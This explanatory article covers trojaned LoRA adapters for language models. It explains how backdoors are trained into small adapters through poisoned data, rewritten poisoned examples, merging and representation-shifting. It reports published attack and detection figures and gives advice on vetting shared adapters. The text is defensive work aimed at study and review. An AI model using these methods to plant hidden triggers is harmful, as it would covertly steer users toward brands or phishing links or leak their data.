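# Trojaned LoRA Adapters for Language Models: How They Work and How to Vet a Shared Adapter

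## What a LoRA adapter is and how one can carry a trojan

A LoRA adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large language model behaves. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a training method that a team at Microsoft introduced in 2021. An adapter works only when a user loads it onto a base model, the full pretrained language model it was trained for. The combination then does a particular job, such as answering medical questions or writing database queries, better than the base model would alone. Because the files are small, people share thousands of them on adapter hubs, sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download them.

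A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a model or adapter that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker picks the trigger in advance, and it can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. An adapter can carry a trojan alongside its advertised skill, and someone who tries it on ordinary questions will probably see only the skill.

### The LoRA update

A language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, a grid of numbers learned in training, to get Wx. In a mid-sized model the vectors often have 4,096 entries, so a typical weight matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers.

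Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of one particular job. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, so each new job produces a new copy of the whole model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a copy takes 350 GB, according to Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method. Their alternative leaves W alone and learns a correction to it:

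W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix with as many rows as W and only r columns. A is short and wide, with r rows and as many columns as W. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two add entry by entry. The number r is the rank, often 8 or 16, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, which makes BA zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. After that only A and B change. (Some papers write the product as AᵀB. The arithmetic is the same.)

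For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, B has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers and A has another 32,768. Together they have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. An adapter usually changes several matrices. Changing two in each of 32 layers would take 4.2 million numbers, or roughly 8 MB at two bytes each. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar size in practice, about 10 MB for an adapter for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, which is itself 14 GB.

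Multiplying the input vector x by A gives r numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of x. Each number then scales one column of B, and the scaled columns are added to the layer's output. A rank-8 correction can therefore respond to eight features of its input and push the output in eight directions. A rank this low is often enough. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and gave a task in a new language as a likely exception.

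### Target modules and files

An adapter's target modules are the matrices it changes. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward (FF) part. Attention moves information between positions in the text and has four projection matrices. The query (Q) and key (K) matrices determine which positions a given position draws on, the value (V) matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output (O) matrix writes the result back to that position. The feed-forward part has two or three more matrices and processes each position separately.

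Hu and colleagues changed only attention matrices, and in most experiments only Q and V. That pair is still the default in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training and loading adapters, though Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide also describes a single setting that covers all the linear layers, including the feed-forward ones. Published adapters therefore differ in which matrices they change. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked with four adapters from public repositories. Three changed only Q and V, and the fourth, a general chatbot, changed all four attention projections and the feed-forward layers.

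A reviewer can read the target modules straight from the download. As Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* explains, a saved adapter consists of:

- a weight file, normally `adapter_model.safetensors`, which holds A and B for every target module under names that give the layer and the projection;
- a configuration file, `adapter_config.json`, which records the type of adapter, its target modules and usually the rank, α and the name of the base model;
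- a README, which serves as the model card and plays no part in loading.

The configuration file only has to specify the adapter type and the target modules, so an uploader can leave out the name of the base model. It can also list, under `modules_to_save`, whole layers that the maker trained and saved in full, in which case the weight file holds more than low-rank pairs. Neither file contains the training data or any record of it. A reviewer can learn from them where the changes are and how large they are, but not what they do.

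### Loading, swapping and merging

The simplest way to use an adapter is to load it beside the model. The software computes Wx and (α/r)BAx separately and adds the results, so W never changes and switching the adapter off restores the base model exactly. This arrangement is the most convenient for vetting because a tester can run the same prompt with and without the adapter and compare the answers.

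A server can also hold one base model in memory with several adapters and choose between them for each request. According to the *LoRA Adapters* page for vLLM, an open-source serving program, the request gives the adapter's name in the field where a model's name would normally go. People who use an application built this way may not know that an adapter is involved. vLLM can also fetch new adapters while it runs, including from Hugging Face, but its documentation warns operators not to use that feature in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. Anyone who can reach the loading function can load an adapter that nobody has vetted.

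Merging adds (α/r)BA to W and stores the sum as a new model. This makes inference a little faster, but according to Hugging Face, the user can no longer disable or unmerge the adapter, and the saved file is as large as the full model. PEFT also has a separate, reversible merge. Anyone who still has the original base weights can subtract them from the merged weights to recover the correction, up to rounding error. Someone who receives a merged model without knowing its exact base cannot, which is a good reason to test the adapter before merging and to keep its file. "Merging" can also mean combining two adapters into one, for instance with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which can introduce a trojan if either adapter carries one.

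### Measuring a trojan

A trojaned medical adapter might answer health questions well but recommend one particular brand of tablet whenever someone asks about gout. The trigger is the topic of gout, and the hidden behaviour is recommending that brand. Liu, Liu and colleagues used a similar hypothetical adapter to introduce the danger.

Three numbers describe a trojaned adapter. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. If the model recommends the brand in response to 90 of 100 gout questions, the rate is 90%. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the same behaviour. If the model recommends the brand in response to 20 of 1,000 questions about other illnesses, the rate is 2%. Task performance is the adapter's score on its advertised task, measured here with a set of medical questions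 that excludes gout.

Even a 2% false trigger rate produces many unwanted brand mentions, because ordinary questions far outnumber triggered ones. Suppose an adapter answers 10,000 questions, ten of them about gout. The trojan inserts the brand as intended in about nine of the gout answers, and by mistake in about 200 others. Those mistakes are the attacker's main risk of being caught, since a tester can find them without knowing the trigger.

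Chen and colleagues tested an attack similar to the gout example. They gave a public medical adapter a trojan that recommends a certain brand of medication when an unrelated topic comes up. With their main method, the attack success rate was 67% and the false trigger rate was 34%, while task performance went from 0.649 to 0.643. A reviewer would not have detected the trojan from the task score, but might have from the false triggers.

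Both rates need a baseline, because a clean adapter can produce the behaviour by accident (the brand may be a sensible recommendation, for example). A clean safety classifier in the same study had a false trigger rate of 4.7%. Success rates from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers count success differently. *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2023) mostly counted answers that contained a target keyword, while *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied a classifier and also counted unreadable answers as successful attacks.

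### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

Write M(x) for the output with a clean adapter, M′(x) for the output with the trojaned one, T for the set of triggered inputs, G for the set of outputs the attacker wants, and S for task performance. The attacker then has three aims:

- **Normal output on clean input:** M′(x) ≈ M(x) for every x outside T.
- **Chosen output on triggered input:** M′(x) is in G for x in T.
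- **Appeal to downloaders:** S(M′) is higher than the base model's score, and preferably at least as high as that of competing adapters.

Published definitions of a trojaned adapter differ slightly. Dong and colleagues require every triggered input to produce the attacker's chosen output, while Chen and colleagues require only one to do so. Measured attacks fall between the two, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen output. Dong and colleagues also formally treat popularity as part of stealth, reasoning that people will spread an adapter only if it matches or beats its honest rivals.

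A trojaned adapter can attract users by improving a task they care about, and it takes almost no effort to try. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives this answer to an old objection to this line of research, that people have no reason to download a stranger's model when reputable makers offer tested ones. However, the attacker's aims conflict with each other. When Chen and colleagues tuned their medical trojan for maximum effect, its attack success rate rose to 86%, but its false trigger rate also rose, to 60%.

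The usual threat model, meaning the assumptions about who can do what, divides control as follows.

| | Attacker | User |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | Chooses the training data and method, tests the result, uploads it | Can read the numbers and run tests, but never sees the training data |
| Configuration and model card | Writes them | Can check the configuration against the weights, but has to take claims about training on trust |
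| Base model | Knows which one the adapter fits, cannot alter it | Supplies it, and can verify it by its hash (a digital fingerprint) |
| Prompts | Does not see them | Supplies them |
| Generation settings and output filters | Has no access | Sets them |

Dong and colleagues assume the attacker has only consumer graphics cards, which are too weak to fine-tune a whole model but powerful enough to train an adapter.

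The row on prompts contains the weakest assumption. Lelle assumes that the attacker cannot put text into a particular user's prompts, so the attacker has to choose a trigger that users will type on their own, such as the name of a disease. But Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant the trigger in documents that the victim will process with the model, or recommend a certain phrasing in the adapter's description. The assumption also holds less well in Lelle's own test case, where the adapter screens incoming prompts for attacks. The people it is supposed to stop write the text it reads, and anyone who knows the trigger can include it. Whoever approves an adapter should therefore ask whose text it will process, and be stricter if strangers will write some of it.

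### Why a small file is no protection

An adapter with 0.4% as many numbers as the matrix it modifies can still carry a trojan. Dong and colleagues count the small size as an obstacle for the attacker, who has to fit both the advertised skill and the hidden link between trigger and output into few parameters. But their rank-8 medical adapters recommended the attacker's chosen drug on more than 92.5% of triggered prompts.

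Lelle tested adapters of different ranks on a base model with 1.5 billion weights, using the same amount of poisoned training data for each. The average attack success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 95% and 97%. Rank 8 weakened the trojan but did not remove it. The experiment covered only one classifier and one trigger, so the exact figures will not carry over to other adapters. But together with the result from Dong and colleagues, it shows that no common rank can be assumed safe.

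The likely explanation is that the adapter has little to learn. The base model can already recognise a question about gout and write the name of a brand, so the adapter only has to connect the two.

### Why a malware scan does not find it

An adapter file can also carry ordinary malicious code. The older `.bin` format uses pickle, a Python storage method that can run code when a program opens the file. The safetensors format prevents this by storing only arrays of numbers, and a scanner can search a `.bin` file for suspicious instructions.

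A trojan in the weights passes both safeguards because it contains no instructions. The brand name appears nowhere in the gout adapter's weight file. The behaviour exists only as a pattern across A and B, and it takes effect when those matrices are applied to the vectors that the base model produces for a question about gout. Nobody can find the trojan by reading the file as one reads code, but some statistical scans do pick out trojaned adapters under the right conditions. *LoRATK* (Liu et al.) therefore goes a little too far in saying that nobody can inspect LoRA weights directly for a trojan.

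A trojan also does damage differently from malicious code, which acts as soon as it runs, with whatever permissions the loading program has. The trojan acts only through the model's output, so the harm depends on how that output is used. If a patient reads it, the harm is bad advice. Dong and colleagues also connected a trojaned model to a command line, where the same kind of adapter led it to download and run a script.

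## Where shared adapters come from and how to check their source

Since a malware scanner cannot find a trojan in an adapter's weights, vetting starts with the adapter's origin. The origin of a base model is rarely a problem, because a company such as Meta or Alibaba publishes it under its own name. Chen and colleagues point out that adapters usually come from individual developers and that no official body certifies them. A reviewer often has little more than an account name to check.

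### How many adapters there are

When Liu and colleagues wrote *LoRATK*, a search for "LoRA" on Hugging Face returned more than 36,000 results. They also counted the adapters shared for four popular base models by 8 May 2025. LoRA adapters made up 1,836 of the 1,909 for Llama 2 7B, or 96%, and between 92% and 96% for each of the other three models, so a reviewer will rarely see other types.

A word search misses adapters that do not use the word, and counts by base model are much higher. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, a table from around mid-2026, lists 94,320 adapters for Alibaba's Qwen models, 38,865 for Google's models and 13,225 for Meta's. The total across its 20 model makers is about 225,700 adapters, for both text and image models. About 48,500 of these are for models from Black Forest Labs and Stability AI, which are known for image generators. *The Appeal and Reality of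 Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) also puts the number of LoRA adapters on the hub in the hundreds of thousands. New uploads arrive faster than people could review them by hand. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that Qwen derivatives of all kinds grew by 180 to 210 repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026.

Most of these adapters have few users. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) took a census of 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven base models and found that 1% of them, about 70 adapters, received 30% of the downloads. (The median rank was 16, at which Lelle's test trojan worked every time.) Downloads are just as uneven across the whole hub, where about half of all models had fewer than 200 in total, according to Hugging Face's spring review (2026). A typical adapter therefore has few earlier users who might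 have noticed a problem. A high download count isn't strong evidence of safety either, because the same review notes that automated systems inflate the numbers for small models.

The people who publish these files have become more important. Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage base models before they reach users.

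### Why people load adapters from strangers

Users have little reason to try a stranger's model when well-known companies offer tested ones, but adapters often have no official alternative. Someone who wants a model to speak as a particular fictional character has to train an adapter or use one that somebody else uploaded. The adapter probably looks like a minor addition because the user already trusts the base model.

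Adapter developers also compete on quality. BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter for the Qwen3.6-27B model, is designed for coding agents and structured tool use. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, singled it out for its strong benchmark results. An adapter of this kind works inside software that can edit files and run commands, which makes it useful but also worth checking, though there is no reason to suspect BTL-3 itself.

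*LoRATK* uses role-play as its main example. Character.ai, a commercial role-play service, reportedly handles 20,000 queries per second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Hobbyists role-play with open models and use adapters to give each character its own voice. Much of this happens in semi-private groups on Discord and in Reddit forums, and some of it is sexual. An adapter shared in a private group may never go through a hub's scanners.

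Hobbyists mostly run adapters on their own machines, where nobody else monitors the output. A company that hosts a model can filter its output, keep logs and intervene. Character.ai, for example, added interventions for conversations about self-harm after the death of a 14-year-old user. Liu and colleagues point out that someone running a local model doesn't get these interventions.

Serving programs such as vLLM, LoRA eXchange and ExLlamaV2 can swap adapters on request. vLLM's developers added the feature after strong demand from users. A user can try several adapters in an afternoon, which means that people load them before anyone has vetted them. Kliukovkin counted 62 research systems for serving many adapters or other variants of one base model, 31 of them from 2026. He found no public log of language-model requests that records which adapter each request used. Outsiders therefore cannot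 tell how much traffic shared adapters handle, or how many people a trojaned one would reach.

### What makers disclose about training data

A reviewer who had the training data could search it for poisoned examples, which would be there in readable text. This is seldom possible. Chen and colleagues sorted 311 LoRA adapters by whether outsiders can get the data behind them:

- For 221 adapters (71%), the data was fully private.
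- For 55 (18%), the maker had altered a public dataset and had not published the code for the changes.
- For 35 (11%), the data was fully public.

The first two groups together make up the 89% that the paper reports. The wording in its introduction would also include adapters trained directly on public datasets in that figure, but the table in its appendix puts them in the remaining 11%. The table is more reliable because its numbers add up.

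A maker may have a good reason to keep training data private, such as when it contains customer messages or patient records. But users then cannot inspect the data, and this is the case for about nine adapters in ten. An attacker who wants to trojan someone else's popular adapter usually cannot get its data either, so Chen and colleagues designed an attack that needs only the weights.

Even for the other 11%, the reviewer has only the maker's word that the adapter was trained solely on the stated dataset. Retraining cannot confirm this, because training starts from random numbers and two runs on the same data produce different weight files. If the data is public and the use is sensitive, it may be simpler to train a new adapter on it. The reviewer then no longer has to trust the uploader, although the dataset could still contain poisoned examples.

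### What hubs check

Hugging Face runs every file in a repository through ClamAV, an open-source malware scanner, each time someone commits a change. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, files get an "ok" or "infected" badge, and a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan or have caused an error. A reviewer should therefore look for the "ok" badge rather than assume that a file without a warning has passed.

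The hub also lists the functions that a pickle file imports. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust and to rely on signed commits. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan model files.

JFrog's scanner checks model files for malicious code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes it as a tool that "detects malicious behavior in machine learning models", but this refers to the behaviour of code inside the file. Because some code in model files is harmless, the scanner analyses what the code would do. It does not prompt the model and read its answer. Hugging Face's hub documentation also lists a search for leaked passwords and keys among its security features, but no test of how a model behaves and no scan of its weights for trojans.

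### What has happened and what researchers have shown

Attackers use hubs to spread malicious code. In May 2026, The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* reported hundreds of malicious models on Hugging Face. Some gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded them, and others stole credentials. The firm Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry of add-on skills for the OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign.

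The article also gives the much larger figure of 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That figure is from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* and dates from April 2025, so it does not describe 2026. It counts anything suspicious, and in JFrog's experience many such findings are false alarms.

All these incidents involve code that runs when someone loads a file or uses a skill. The article calls some of them backdoors, in the older security sense of a secret way into a computer. None of them is a trojan in a model's weights, so they aren't evidence of how common such trojans are.

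The evidence for trojaned language-model adapters comes from experiments. These show that the attack works, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many such adapters are in circulation. Dong and colleagues reported their attack to Hugging Face, which acknowledged it and recommended checking a platform where people report vulnerabilities. The researchers went through the reported projects and found no trojaned adapters. The final version of their paper appeared in 2025, so the check doesn't cover later uploads. It is also weak evidence for the period it does cover, because the platform contains only what somebody has noticed, and users are unlikely to notice a good trojan.

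### The same problem in image generation

People who generate images share and combine adapters even more freely, and researchers have tested real platforms' checks on them. A case study by the cloud company Runpod reported that 868,069 LoRA adapters a month were trained on Civitai, an image-model hub. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *Customization under Fire* and note that the most popular adapters get hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads. (They are not the team behind the 89% survey.) Users choose adapters mostly by preview pictures, titles and ratings.

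The team made trojaned image adapters that put a brand's logo or a phishing link into pictures. They uploaded these to Civitai and to Liblib, a similar platform, where all of them passed the standard checks and worked on the platforms' own image generators. On Civitai the attack success rate was 85% to 100%, depending on the adapter and the attack. Both platforms looked for copies of existing files and moderated images, but did not inspect weights. The researchers kept the uploads private and later deleted them. This protected other users, but it also meant that no user could report the adapters. The researchers do not claim that the adapters would have survived later rescans or complaints. Both platforms acknowledged the report without giving plans for a fix.

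A publisher's good name doesn't rule out a trojan, because an honest person who merges adapters could pass one on without knowing it. Researchers merged a trojaned adapter with a clean one in equal parts, merged the result with another clean one, and continued through five merges. The attack success rate stayed at 100%. In a separate test, giving the clean adapter one and a half times the weight of the trojaned one lowered the phishing attack's success rate from 97.6% to 75.2%.

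A second attack, MasqLoRA, shows that building a good trojan can take some skill. In *When LoRA Betrays* (CVPR 2026), Lyu, Xu and colleagues wanted an adapter that draws a car when someone asks for a car and a cat when someone asks for a "cool car". Ordinary training on poisoned examples had a success rate of about 5%, because the model represents the two phrases in nearly the same way and a low-rank correction has trouble producing opposite results for them. MasqLoRA instead moves the model's representation of the trigger phrase close to that of the target. This raised the success rate to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ordinary prompts, a standard score for how well a picture fits its prompt was 31.4 with the trojaned adapter and 32.4 with a clean one.

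These percentages do not apply to language models, which have no separate image generator to steer. The hub is in much the same position, though, because it hosts files from strangers and checks what it can see in them, but cannot see how they will make a model behave.

### Checking the publisher

Provenance checks reduce the number of people who could have planted a trojan and confirm that the file in use is the one somebody tested, but they do not detect trojans.

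A reviewer should first check how long the publisher's account has existed, what else it has published, and whether a known person or organisation links to it from their own website. The link must come from their website because anyone can put a university's name in a profile. A publisher with a good record has a reputation to lose, but someone else may now control the account, and the publisher may not know everything about an adapter built from other people's work. If the model card mentions merging, the reviewer should ask for the names of the source adapters and check those too.

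Reviewers should be especially suspicious of copies. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public adapter, adds a trojan and uploads the result as a working adapter for the same task. Chen, Li and colleagues describe an attacker who offers a free version of a popular paid adapter. In their pilot, harmless-looking variants of popular image adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours, so early popularity is weak evidence that an adapter is safe. When an original exists, the reviewer should use it. If the uploader says that a copy is unmodified, its weight file should be identical to the original's. Any difference needs an explanation, especially if the copy changes target modules that the original left alone.

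An account name can also pass to a new owner. Software usually finds an adapter by an address made of the account name and the repository name. If a publisher deletes or renames an account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can recreate the repository at the same address. Every script that uses the address, and anyone following a tutorial that does, will then fetch the new owner's file. Warning signs include a recent creation date on a supposedly old account and a history that starts long after the adapter was first mentioned elsewhere. If a reviewer cannot confirm that the name probably still belongs to the original publisher, they should treat the publisher as new.

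### Checking the file

The next step is to compare the file with its description. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), only 6 of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed an audit for the base model that the auditors had specified. Of those that loaded, two thirds were for a different base model, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they changed almost nothing. The pass rate overstates how many adapters are faulty, because many of the mismatched ones would work well on the base they were made for. It does show what can happen when someone picks an adapter by model family without checking the exact version. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs* reports similar problems. Some adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had weights whose shapes did not fit the stated base model, and others contained abnormally large or invalid numbers.

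Most such faults probably come from carelessness, but they still matter for vetting because a behaviour test on the wrong base model may miss a trojan that works on the right one. If an adapter passes these checks, it fits its base model and has some effect on it, but the reviewer still has to find out what that effect is.

A shared adapter should be in safetensors format, not pickle, and should load without custom code from its repository. Scanning a pickle file is a poor substitute for using safetensors. Canonical's *OOSC4 AI Odyssey*, a set of conference slides, describes attacks from 2026 that got past both PickleScan, a widely used scanner, and the restricted loading mode in PyTorch, the library that reads most of these files. Safetensors prevents code from being hidden in the weight file, but the adapter can still contain a trojan.

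A Hugging Face repository records each change as a commit with its own identifier. Pinning an adapter means loading it from the specific commit that the reviewer approved, so later changes to the repository don't affect it. Without a pinned commit, software normally loads the latest version, so a publisher could offer a clean adapter during vetting and replace it a week later. Short-lived replacements have happened in related software. The Next Web reports that in spring 2026 attackers controlled the PyTorch Lightning package for 42 minutes, which exposed anyone who installed the newest version during that time.

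A checksum shows whether an adapter file has changed since it was reviewed. The reviewer records the file's hash, for instance using SHA-256, and the operator computes it again before each deployment and compares the two. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so a match proves that the file is the one the reviewer tested, but not who made it. A checksum copied from the download page mainly rules out a damaged download, because anyone who can replace the file there can usually replace the checksum too.

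The record should include the configuration file, because someone could change the adapter's strength by editing α there without touching the weight file. For three of the four image trojans that Chen, Li and colleagues tested on one adapter, the attack success rate was close to zero at half strength and over 90% at full strength. Testing an adapter at one strength therefore may not reveal a trojan that works at another. It is also wise to deploy from a private copy of both files, in case someone changes them or the publisher deletes the repository.

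### What a signature proves

A publisher creates a digital signature by hashing the file and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's owner signed exactly this file. Hugging Face supports signed commits, which do the same for a version of a repository. The Canonical slides recommend signing model files of any format with OpenSSF Model Signing, an open standard, and Sigstore, a service that can link a signature to an account such as an email address.

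A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account approved these exact bytes. It doesn't prove that the signer is honest or that the adapter behaves safely, so the slides' summary of the advice, "Signed = Trusted", is too strong. The maker of the gout adapter described earlier could give it a valid signature.

Signatures help most when the reviewer already knows the publisher and got the public key from somewhere other than the adapter's own page. They then protect against a reclaimed name or a stolen hub password, because the new holder of the account does not have the old key. If an adapter from a known publisher arrives unsigned or signed with a different key, the reviewer should hold it until the publisher confirms the change through another channel.

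## How a trojaned adapter keeps its advertised performance

Once a reviewer has the right file, the natural next step is to test the adapter on its advertised task. Lelle notes that people often deploy adapters after little more than a quick sanity check. A high benchmark score confirms that the adapter has the skill its model card describes, but is very weak evidence that it has no trojan, because an attacker can often train the skill and a trojan into the same file with little loss of either.

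### What a benchmark score can register

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and a trojan changes only the answers in which it appears. If a share q of the questions contain the trigger, the attack success rate is s and the false trigger rate is f, then the trojan's behaviour appears in this share of the answers:

qs + (1 − q)f

Suppose the gout adapter, with the same rates as before (s = 90% and f = 2%), is tested on 1,000 medical questions, three of them about gout. The brand name would appear in about 23 answers. Even if all 23 were marked wrong, the score would fall by only 2.3 percentage points. It would probably fall by less, since an answer can be correct and still mention a brand. A multiple-choice test that is scored only on the chosen letter would not detect the brand name at all.

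All this assumes that learning the trojan did not damage the skill itself. Whether it does depends on how the attacker trained the adapter.

### Training the task and the trojan together

In the plain method, the attacker takes an ordinary training set for the task and adds a small number of triggered examples. Each of these pairs an input that contains the trigger with the output the attacker wants. Training then runs as usual. If triggered examples make up a share p of the data, training reduces the combined error

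L = (1 − p)L_task + pL_trojan

where L_task and L_trojan are the average errors on the two kinds of example. At p = 2%, the task counts 49 times as much as the trojan, so one might expect the trojan to get lost. There are two likely reasons why it doesn't. The ordinary examples lack the trigger, so they hardly pull against the trojan. And the attacker's output is one that the model would not expect, so its error on triggered examples starts high, and large errors cause large changes to the weights.

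A small adapter can hold both the advertised task and the trojan behavior. For an input vector x, each row a of matrix A produces the number a·x, which scales one column of B. Suppose the trigger adds a vector t to the input. If a·t is large and a·x is close to zero for ordinary inputs, this row and its column have almost no effect until the trigger appears. In a rank-8 adapter, that leaves seven rows for the task. In real adapters, both behaviors are spread over many rows and layers.

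The same sketch explains false triggers. An input that resembles the trigger partly lines up with t, so it can set off the same response. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that inputs activated the trojan less often the less they resembled the real trigger.

### The code and maths adapters of 2024

*LoRA-as-an-Attack* (Liu et al., February 2024) was an early demonstration of the plain method. Liu and colleagues used two adapters for Llama 2 7B, a coding assistant trained on about 20,000 examples and a maths solver trained on about 800. They made two copies of each adapter and put a different trojan in each copy. One trojan put the word "Amazon" into answers to questions about OpenAI, and the other made answers about Joe Biden negative.

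Triggered examples equal to 1% to 2% of the task data were enough, which is 200 to 400 examples for the coding adapter and 8 to 16 for the maths adapter. The coding scores below come from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and the maths scores from MathQA, a set of word problems. GPT-3.5 rated how positive the answers about Biden were, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Task score | OpenAI answers naming Amazon | Positivity about Biden |
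|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, coding | 0.174 | – | – |
| Clean coding adapter | 0.198 | 0% | 73 |
| With Amazon trojan | 0.194 | 85% | – |
| With Biden trojan | 0.220 | – | 30 |
| Llama 2, maths | 0.277 | – | – |
| Clean maths adapter | 0.302 | 0% | 76 |
| With Amazon trojan | 0.299 | 92.5% | – |
| With Biden trojan | 0.293 | – | 32 |

MBPP's test set has 500 problems, so the clean coding adapter solved 99 and the one with the Amazon trojan solved 97. Chance moves such a score by about nine problems in either direction, so this gap is probably luck. The Biden trojan's higher score is probably luck too, and nobody could have picked out the trojaned adapters from these numbers.

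However, the experiment was an easy case for the attacker. Questions about a politician or a company have almost nothing in common with programming exercises, so learning the trojan was unlikely to interfere with learning to code. A trojan that changed the code itself, such as by adding a security flaw whenever a certain library came up, would have been a harder test. The study also reported no false trigger rates and used the benchmark scores as its evidence of stealth.

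Liu and colleagues suggest that the task and the trojan are stored in different parts of the adapter. They found that removing the feed-forward part of the maths adapter weakened the trojan without lowering the maths score.

### Rewriting the poisoned examples

The plain method worked less easily when Dong and colleagues tried it on LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion weights, using a general-purpose training set. They attached a fixed phrase to the question as the trigger and a fixed sentence with a phishing link to the answer. The attack needed about 30% of the data to be poisoned. It also worked less well when the phrase and the sentence came at the end of the text, because a closing sentence depends on everything the model has already written, which the attacker cannot predict.

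The improved attack, POLISHED, uses a stronger model, GPT-3.5, to rewrite the poisoned examples as fluent text, with the trigger in a natural request and the attacker's content in a natural answer. In one variant GPT-3.5 paraphrased the existing answer, and in another it wrote a new one. This cost less than $20 per dataset. The rewriting is meant to let the adapter learn the link between trigger and output as knowledge, as it might learn which drug treats which disease, without having to memorise a particular sentence.

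On the LLaMA models, POLISHED produced the attacker's content more often than the plain method did. Its answers were also about as close to the reference answers as a clean adapter's were. In one example, a user asks for references on building a PC and gets a helpful-sounding recommendation of the attacker's site. Both the request and the wording of the reply are ordinary, so a reviewer can't count on a trigger being a strange code word.

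POLISHED failed on ChatGLM2, a Chinese-English model with 6 billion weights. When Dong and colleagues poisoned 1% of a Chinese medical dataset, or 100 examples, the attack success rate was above 90% with the plain method and below 20% with POLISHED. (The 92.5% quoted earlier for their medical adapters therefore came from the plain method.)

They put this down to too much variety. In the rewritten medical data, 90% to 97% of the sentences carrying the attacker's content were different from one another, compared with 44% to 59% in the English data. A sentence that always opens the same way is easier for the adapter to memorise. If this explanation is right, POLISHED still relies partly on memorised wording, and not only on the adapter learning the link as knowledge.

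### Looking for the trojan in ordinary answers

Dong and colleagues also tested whether anyone would notice something wrong in a trojaned adapter's answers to ordinary questions. They first counted false triggers across all the adapters they had made. The highest rate was 0.97%, or five of 518 answers, and most adapters had far lower rates. A reviewer who read 50 answers from a typical adapter would probably see nothing wrong.

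Chen and colleagues also tried two-step fine-tuning, in which they further trained four finished public adapters on data containing the trojan. This method gave the attacker much worse results.

| Adapter | Clean task score | Trojaned task score | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 0.931 | 0.931 | 82% | 15% |
| General chatbot | 0.830 | 0.811 | 86% | 78% |
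| Personal-data masker | 0.957 | 0.957 | 84% | 61% |
| Medical adviser | 0.649 | 0.640 | 64% | 60% |

The task scores barely changed, even though three of the four adapters misbehaved on most trigger-free inputs. For example, the masker is supposed to hide names and addresses, but its trojan leaks them. The trojaned masker matched the clean score exactly despite a false trigger rate of 61%.

The two studies' results may differ for several reasons. Dong and colleagues looked for a made-up web address or drug name, which a model would almost never write by accident. Chen and colleagues used looser targets for some adapters, such as a negative tone, and continued training on small datasets with a high share of poisoned examples. A reviewer therefore can't assume that false triggers will or won't reveal a trojan.

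In the next test, GPT-4 compared answers from the 33-billion-weight LLaMA, fitted with each adapter, with answers from GPT-3.5 on 80 ordinary questions. The clean adapter won 19 comparisons, tied 16 and lost 45. Adapters made with POLISHED lost between 35 and 44. Dong and colleagues present this as a slight improvement, but some of those adapters also won less often. One won 12, tied 24 and lost 44, which is a little worse than the clean adapter if a tie counts as half a win. With only 80 questions, these differences may be due to chance, so the fairest conclusion is that the test showed no consistent loss of quality.

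Human judges did no better at spotting the trojan. Thirty computer science graduate students, all familiar with poisoning attacks, compared answers from a clean model and a trojaned model to ten ordinary questions. For each pair, they said which answer was better and which model was trojaned. A correct identification scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0, so judges who could not tell the models apart would average about 0.5. The average was 0.407 for POLISHED and 0.426 for FUSION, an attack that merges a trojan into an existing adapter.

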